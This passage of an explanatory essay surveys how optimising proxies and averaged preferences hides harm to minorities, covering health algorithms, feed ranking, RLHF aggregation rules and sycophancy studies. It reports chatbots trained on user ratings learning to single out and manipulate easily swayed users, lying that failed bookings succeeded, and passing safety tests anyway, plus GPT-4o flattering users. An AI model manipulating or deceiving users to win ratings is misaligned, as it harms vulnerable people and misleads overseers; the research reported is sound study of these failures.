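Language model developers commonly use a different measure of distance, KL divergence, which penalises very unusual outputs less heavily. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get arbitrarily high reward under this penalty while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, usefulness can keep growing as developers relax the penalty.

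Staying close to existing behaviour also preserves whatever is wrong with it. If a city's buses have never served one district, the penalty does not discourage a plan that continues to leave it out, but it would count against a plan to start service there, because that would be unusual.

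## Cases in which a good average hid harm to a few

In each of the four systems below, a population-wide figure looked good while some people, or something people cared about, fared badly.

| System | Goal | Proxy | Way of combining people | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health risk score | Extra care for the sickest patients | Predicted cost of care | A ranking with a cut-off | Sick Black patients with low costs |
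| Twitter's feed | Posts that people value | Predicted replies, retweets and viewing time | Average use of the platform | Readers of political posts |
| Chatbots in a training experiment | Good advice | Thumbs-up from simulated users | Total ratings | The 2% of users who were easy to manipulate |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | A helpful assistant | Several signals, including users' ratings | Averages across test users | Users who needed to hear disagreement |

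### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that affected millions of patients. Its risk score predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

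The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical histories. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Equal spending did not mean equal need, because Black patients had poorer access to care, which lowered their costs, and more of their spending went on emergencies such as complications of diabetes.

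The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the health of people with equal scores. Two obvious checks would have missed it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so comparing its accuracy by race would have shown nothing wrong. A simple count might have suggested that the programme favoured Black patients, because they made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who received extra help.

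Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a swap to estimate how many Black patients were missing out, according to a summary by the health policy foundation NIHCM. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swap raised the Black share of those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also retrained the algorithm on patients' health data instead of insurance claims. PBS reports that the original algorithm failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and that the new version reduced this number to under 8,000.

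*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, the algorithm's maker found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients and began working with the researchers on a fix.

Later research has made this kind of bias easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the cost example. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased of three prediction targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. But someone must first suspect which group is disadvantaged and have a better measure to try. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that researchers still have no agreed quantitative method for routinely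 checking health algorithms already in use.

### What people click on and what they say they want

In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The company's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the ranking also showed people what they said they wanted.

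The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Tweets in the algorithm's feed expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). A company that checked only average satisfaction would have found a small improvement and missed the loss on political tweets.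 That loss affected the many people who read such tweets, rather than a separate minority of users.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new feed contained less anger and less partisanship. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what readers want gives no weight to the people the tweets attack. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

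The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram, changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. The audit is therefore good evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, but weaker evidence of lasting harm. Platforms rarely observe what users say they want, and Milli and colleagues report that engagement remains the main target.

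### Training a chatbot to please its users

A chatbot can go further than a feed because it can write something different for each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training small language models to get higher ratings from users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones.

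The experiments covered four settings: therapy-like chats, a booking service whose software kept failing, advice about risky choices, and political questions. When every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then tested a more realistic version of the therapy setting, in which most simulated users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when those few were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

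Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. Of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up to honest advice about drinking and a thumbs-down to encouragement to drink, while two do the reverse. A chatbot that is honest with everyone scores 98, and one that encourages everyone scores 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart scores 100 by encouraging only those two users to drink.

A more egalitarian rule would not correct this, because the users harmed by the chatbot's encouragement give it the highest ratings. Under honest advice, those two users give the lowest ratings, so a chatbot that maximised the minimum rating would also encourage them to drink.

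Standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity did not reveal the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same on them as it had before training. These tests use general questions, which may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **More safety training:** they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
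- **Filtering:** another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk customers out of travelling.

No real people took part in these experiments, which is their biggest weakness. The researchers decided how exploitable users would respond, and they concede that their advice setting was unrealistic. In the main therapy experiment, users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible, although the result held when the chatbot wasn't told that they were. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group if that group gives the wrong feedback, but they can't show how many real users would give such feedback, or how a much larger model with different training would behave.

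### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including changes to the model's memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

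OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally gave good results. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

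The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that one version won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was sycophantic. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts.

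OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The flattery was obvious to many of them, but severe harm to a few was harder to see. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show what the April update caused, because *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* dates some of the first warning signs to March. The restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

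OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### Small shares of a very large population

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of users who show signs of crisis in a given week. Platformer converted these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column assumes the shares had not changed by then.

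| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The figures also include people who would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, so they measure how many vulnerable people a bad update could reach rather than how many ChatGPT has harmed.

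OpenAI estimated that a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that broke its guidelines for such conversations. The estimate doesn't measure how users fared afterwards. The replies are also hard to judge, since the clinicians who rated them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Users' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring wellbeing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

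Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often with signs of regret. Ratings therefore seem to fall mainly when the user notices the harm. The classifiers made some mistakes, and their data covered single conversations, not what happened to people later.

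Average use, like average satisfaction, can hide what happens to a few users. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but a small share, which OpenAI puts at less than 2%, use it for more than three hours without a break. On the day OpenAI published these figures, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide or self-harm. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts became active.

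Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Very heavy use therefore deserves attention, though the result could be because heavy use harms people or because unhappy people use chatbots more. The same doubt applies to a study linking chatbot use for mental health support with depression and anxiety, reported in PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (December 2026).

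*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over time, which helps to establish whether chatbot use or low wellbeing came first. It found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) gives stronger evidence about causes because it randomly assigned people at several institutions to use or not use Flourish, an app designed to support wellbeing. It measured their moods and relationships directly, and found that positive emotions and feelings of belonging improved among those offered the app. But these results are averages for a purpose-built app, so they do not show whether a few participants got worse or how a general chatbot would affect people.

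### How many people a check needs

Suppose an update lowers the wellbeing of 2% of users by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If it doesn't affect anyone else, a mean of 7 falls only to 6.96. If it also raises the wellbeing of the other 98% by 0.05 points each, the mean rises to about 7.01, so even a very large sample wouldn't reveal the harm through a fall in the mean.

Even without those gains, an A/B test would need a very large sample. Let *h* be the share of users harmed and *d* the size of their loss in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many users:

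$$n_{\text{overall mean}} \approx \frac{15.7}{h^2d^2}, \qquad n_{\text{subgroup}} \approx \frac{15.7}{h\,d^2}.$$

The subgroup formula assumes that the testers recruit users at random but can identify the vulnerable ones and compare them separately. The table assumes a loss of one standard deviation, which is 2 points if wellbeing has a standard deviation of 2.

| Share of users harmed | Fall in the overall mean (standard deviations) | Users per version to detect it in the overall mean | Users per version with a subgroup check |
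|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 39,000 | 800 |
| 0.15% | 0.0015 | 7 million | 10,500 |
| 0.07% | 0.0007 | 32 million | 22,400 |

When 2% of users are vulnerable, checking only that subgroup reduces the sample by a factor of 50. About 16 vulnerable users per version are enough, but testers have to recruit 800 users per version to find them. The test could be much smaller if a clinic or support group helped to recruit vulnerable users directly.

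Testers often don't know which group to examine. If they divide users into 50 equal groups and test each one at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false alarms even when the update harms nobody. Testing each group at the 0.1% level instead would avoid most of these, but would raise the required sample from about 800 to 1,700 users per version. They also need to form the groups from information recorded before the update, because an update that changes how much people use a chatbot would also change who counts as a heavy user.

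Rare conditions are hard to identify accurately. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where a test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 99% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 70 have these signs. The classifier flags 69 of them and 999 other people, so only about 6% of the flagged group has the signs. If the update harms only users with these signs, the harm is hard to detect among so many unaffected people, and the required sample rises from 22,400 to about 350,000 users per version.

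A subgroup check also fails if it uses the proxy to measure outcomes. In Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, a comparison of ratings would have shown the exploitable 2% of users becoming more satisfied. The researchers found the harm by examining what the chatbot told those users.

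## How training on human preferences combines people's views

In the chatbot experiments above, ratings were a bad measure of welfare because some users gave high ratings to replies that harmed them. Even if everybody reliably preferred what was better for them, developers training a model on those preferences would still have to combine the views of people who disagree. The standard method combines them using an aggregation rule that looks like a statistical detail.

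### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that developers have already trained on good examples of the task. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person (a rater) picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons from many raters.
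2. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts the raters' choices.
3. Developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

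$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

In the third step, developers look for the model π that maximises

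$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where π(*y*) is the chance that the model gives answer *y*, KL is the measure of distance mentioned earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the chance of each answer is proportional to its starting chance multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.4 higher. If λ is 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore turn a small lead in score into near certainty.

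These formulas don't include who made each choice. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model learns the same scores as it would if all of them preferred A but picked B by mistake 40% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating disagreement as noise around a shared truth. When raters really do disagree, fitting the scores determines whose preferences prevail.

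### A mild majority against an intense minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Richer students find the information a slight nuisance, while poorer students may need it to afford college. Suppose the two groups have these welfare levels:

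| Group | Share of raters | Chatbot mentions the grant | Chatbot leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 60% | 5 | 6 |
| Lower-income students | 40% | 9 | 2 |
| Average | | 6.6 | 4.4 |

If all students pick the answer that is better for them, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores that answer about 0.4 higher, and with λ at 0.1 the chatbot leaves out the grant 98% of the time. Average welfare is about 4.4, although 6.6 was possible. If the grant raised lower-income students' welfare to 900 instead of 9, the comparisons would be the same. Median welfare is also higher when the grant is left out, at 6 compared with 5.

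Mistakes by raters can improve the result. People choose less consistently when they care less, so how often they make mistakes gives some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the student's own welfare levels as the scores. Higher-income students have only 1 unit at stake and pick their preferred answer 73% of the time. Lower-income students have 7 units at stake and almost never make a mistake. The answer that mentions the grant now wins 56% of comparisons.

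However, raters' errors don't generally provide enough information to rank answers by average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters always choose the answer they prefer, no method can do this reliably from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many it has. They also warn against assuming that stronger preferences should always count for more, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

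### The Borda rule

With more than two answers, the reward model follows a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues state that, in the ideal case where developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give every answer any score, the learned scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

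The proof is short. When the fit is as good as possible, changing any one answer's score slightly doesn't improve it. This happens only if the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts an answer will win equals the share it really wins:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where *z* is a randomly chosen alternative. The right-hand side increases with *r*(*y*), and the formula is the same for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher learned score. Ernst Zermelo used this equation in 1929 to rank the players in a tournament, and Siththaranjan and colleagues stated the result for RLHF.

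Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

B has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Every rater puts B first or second, while 40% put A last. The Borda rule tends to favour compromises like B. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Like other rules discussed earlier, the Borda rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

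Developers often change the rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training and discard the size of the majority. This step, which looks like data cleaning, makes the reward model follow Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The winner changes to A, as the last column shows.

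### Near-duplicates and shared parameters

Borda scores also depend on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose developers add three paraphrases of A that raters can't tell apart from the original. Each version of A now wins half its comparisons with the other three, and its Borda score falls to 54%. But B is now compared with A more often and with C less often, so its score falls further, to 52%, which puts it below A even though no rater's preferences have changed.

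Language models make this problem more likely, because they often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers must then choose how to measure closeness, and that choice can also affect which answer wins.

Real reward models also differ from the ideal case because they can't score each answer separately, since the same parameters determine the scores of all answers. Suppose a reward model could score answers only by their length. If raters usually prefer longer answers, it will score a long answer above a short one even where every rater prefers the short one. Ge and colleagues proved that, under a broad class of training formulas, any reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer can rank a pair of answers in the opposite order to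 every rater, which the Borda rule would never do.

### How much average welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far training methods can fall short of the best possible average welfare. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while one with a distortion of 4 might achieve only a quarter of it.

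Their model puts each person's welfare from an answer between 0 and 1. A person picks answer *x* over answer *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where *u* is that person's welfare and β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12},$$

which is about β/2 when β is large. The numerator is the effect on a person's vote, per unit of welfare, when the person has a very mild preference. The denominator is the effect when the person has the strongest possible preference. Mild preferences produce more votes per unit of welfare because σ flattens out, since nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

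Suppose that β = 5 and that one special answer gives 2.5% of people a welfare of 1 and everyone else 0. Every other answer gives those 2.5% a welfare of 0 and everyone else 0.01. The special answer's average welfare is about two and a half times that of any other, but every comparison comes out very close to 50–50. The special answer is therefore indistinguishable from the others in the comparisons, and a method would need luck to find it among many answers.

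Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion possible in this setting. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to write answers that people prefer to the other's. No other model allowed by the same drift limit can beat the resulting model on average. The resulting model must therefore win at least half its comparisons with the model that has the highest average welfare, which is enough to prove that its distortion is at most *D*. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each answer loses to another by two to one. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

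The table compares the guarantees. The last column covers standard RLHF without a drift penalty, for which Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most *D* squared.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning: guaranteed share of the best average | Standard RLHF: share guaranteed by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
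| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The true guarantee for standard RLHF may be better than the figure in the last column, but for large β it is at most about half that of Nash learning.

With a drift penalty, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and people value three answers as follows:

| Answer | Welfare of 999 people in 1,000 | Welfare of the other person |
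|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often (0.10% of the time, against 0.06% for A) because one person in 1,000 loves it. If almost all the comparisons in the data involve C, the reward model will score B above A. This would be harmless if the language model could switch to C, but if the starting model hardly ever gives C, a strict drift limit keeps C rare, and training shifts the language model from A to B. Average welfare is then about a hundredth of what it is with A.

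This case arises only when the answers that raters compare differ greatly from those the starting model gives. Usually the starting model writes the answers being compared, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the two match. A large mismatch may be more realistic for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of pairing the models, the top-ranked model's average welfare could be lower than another's by any factor, however large.

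Low distortion doesn't protect minorities. When raters make no mistakes, Nash learning without a drift penalty always gives the answer that wins a majority against every other answer, if there is one. In the college example, a model trained this way would never mention the grant.

### Who gains and who loses

Distortion concerns only the average. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published a way to calculate the effect on each person. They assume that people judge options by adding up features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney, with each person giving the features different weights. A model's impact is then a list with one number per feature:

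$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - \tfrac12)\,\alpha\big],$$

where *p* is the chance that the model picks the first of two options, α is the list of differences between their features, and the average covers all the decisions the model will make. Multiplying each number in ψ by a person's weight for that feature, and adding up the results, gives that person's welfare compared with deciding everything by coin toss.

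Suppose a charity must choose between two recipients for a food donation. The first has 1 unit more need, and the second is 1 unit closer. Ana gives need a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1, so she prefers the first by 2. Ben's weights are 1 and 2, so he prefers the second by 1. If a model picks the first recipient 80% of the time, rather than the 50% of a coin toss, Ana gains 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and Ben loses 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

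To measure a participant's influence, Wojtowicz and colleagues retrain the model without that person's data and calculate how everyone else's welfare changes. If the charity's model picked the first recipient 95% of the time when retrained without Ben's data, Ana's gain would be 0.9. Ben's participation would therefore lower Ana's gain by 0.3 and reduce his own loss from 0.45 to 0.3.

They also prove that, if the training questions match those the model will face, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on each person as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. The college chatbot would then mention the grant 40% of the time. This result holds for a model that chooses answers as often as the fitted scores predict. With stronger optimisation, such as λ = 0.1 in the earlier calculation, the chatbot mentions the grant only 2% of the time.

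If raters never make mistakes and the same mix of raters judges every question, pooled RLHF becomes a "random dictatorship", which has the same average effect as picking one rater at random and deciding every question that person's way. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to calculate how much lower average welfare would be under a random dictatorship than under the model that maximises it. The majority margin is the average gap between the two sides on a question, so a margin of 60 points means an average split of 80% to 20%.

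| Dataset | What people chose between | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two answers from a language model | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

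The loss is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on which features make an option better but disagree about how much. In the other two datasets, they often disagree about whether a feature is good or bad. In theory, the loss could be almost total if a few people cared intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly preferred the opposite, but none of the four datasets has this pattern.

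Averages again conceal individual losses. Among the 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment data, some would do worse under pooled RLHF than with answers chosen at random. Some would also do worse than random under the model that maximises average welfare, so the way RLHF pools the data is not the only cause of these losses.

The estimates of individual influence are much less reliable than those of total welfare. When the researchers split each person's choices into two halves and estimated everyone's influence from each half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.08 for the trolley problems. In the kidney data, "welfare" measures only how well decisions match the respondents' opinions, not what happens to the patients.

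### When pooling works

Pooling everyone's comparisons is easy, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. For example, raters who compare two summaries of a news article may want the same thing and differ mainly because some read carelessly. Averaging over many raters then removes those errors.

Some real disagreement is harmless too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers by average welfare if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The college example breaks this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about ordinary advice, and the people who differ from the average all do so for the same reason.

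Developers can look for cases where raters judge answers by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The features of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness data alone and 77% with harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with the two combined, a sign that the raters were applying different standards.

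The predicted range can also make a model safer. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model, which judged answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores, preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This version applies a quantile rule to standards instead of people, so it marks down an answer that is excellent by one standard but terrible by the other.

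### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF for cases where groups of raters want different things. An algorithm sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a separate reward model for each group. Developers then train one language model to maximise the score of the group whose score is lowest. In a test on film reviews, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not make it concise. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that such a model must fall short of a group's ideal by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive.

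In the college example, the rule would make the chatbot mention the grant half the time, which gives both groups an average of 5.5. This is much better for lower-income students than the 2 they get if the chatbot never mentions it. But always mentioning the grant would give them 9 and reduce the higher-income students' average by only half a unit, to 5. Maximising the minimum rules this out because the higher-income students would then be the worst-off group.

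The calculation also assumes that the groups' scores share a common zero, which comparisons can't establish. If we add 4 to both of the lower-income students' scores, the reward model predicts the same choices. But their scores are then 13 and 6, so the minimum is highest if the chatbot never mentions the grant. Developers who want to help the worst-off group therefore need other evidence of how well off each group is.

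They also need more information from each rater. Suppose two answers each win half of their comparisons. People may be indifferent, or split between two camps with strong opposing preferences, and a rule that favours equality could treat these cases differently. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison per rater isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, but two can be under certain conditions. The time raters take to choose can also help show how strongly they feel.

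### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can give different people different answers. If the college chatbot had each student's family income, it could mention the grant only to those who need it, which would raise average welfare to 7.2.

Training a separate model for each group is simple when nobody belongs to more than one. With ten overlapping groups, such as women, students and people over 60, there could be 1,024 combinations, and most would have little data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single model that uses each user's group memberships. For every group on a list fixed in advance, they guarantee the same distortion limit, *D*, that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. They compare each group's welfare with what it would get from the best single mix of answers for that group.

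They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The total number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so protecting a group with 1% of users takes about 50 times as many as protecting one with half of them. The system must also be given each user's groups, both in training and in use, and someone has to identify the right groups beforehand.

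Developers can go further and estimate a reward for each person. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers usually model each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared patterns. Halpern and colleagues warn that full personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. A system that adapts to each user can also learn which users are easy to manipulate, as the therapy chatbot described earlier did.

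None of this helps when one decision binds everyone. A hospital can't give the same kidney to different patients to satisfy different respondents.

### Choosing the rule openly

For shared decisions, developers can estimate each person's preferences separately and then combine them with a rule they have chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while keeping every participant above a floor, such as the welfare that person would get from random answers. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

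In the Community Alignment data, such floors removed the worst individual outcomes, and higher floors reduced average welfare more. A few raters accounted for most of this reduction. If one of them left the dataset, everyone else would gain, so a developer who cared only about the average would have a reason to leave out the people the floor was meant to protect.

An explicit rule also gives power to whoever sets the floors and weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that developers already set such weights in pooled RLHF when they decide whom to hire as raters. In the college example, the chatbot would favour mentioning the grant if lower-income students made up 60% of the raters instead of 40%, even if its users were the same.

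## Learning the welfare function from people

Developers could try to learn an aggregation rule from decisions that people have already made, or from people's answers to a series of questions, instead of choosing one themselves.

### Recovering a rule from past decisions

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health officials had to decide when to close schools, which protected medically vulnerable people at the expense of pupils and parents. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask what rule could explain such decisions. They assume that the decision-maker maximises some power mean of people's welfare, and try to find its exponent *p*, which sets how much extra weight the worse-off receive.

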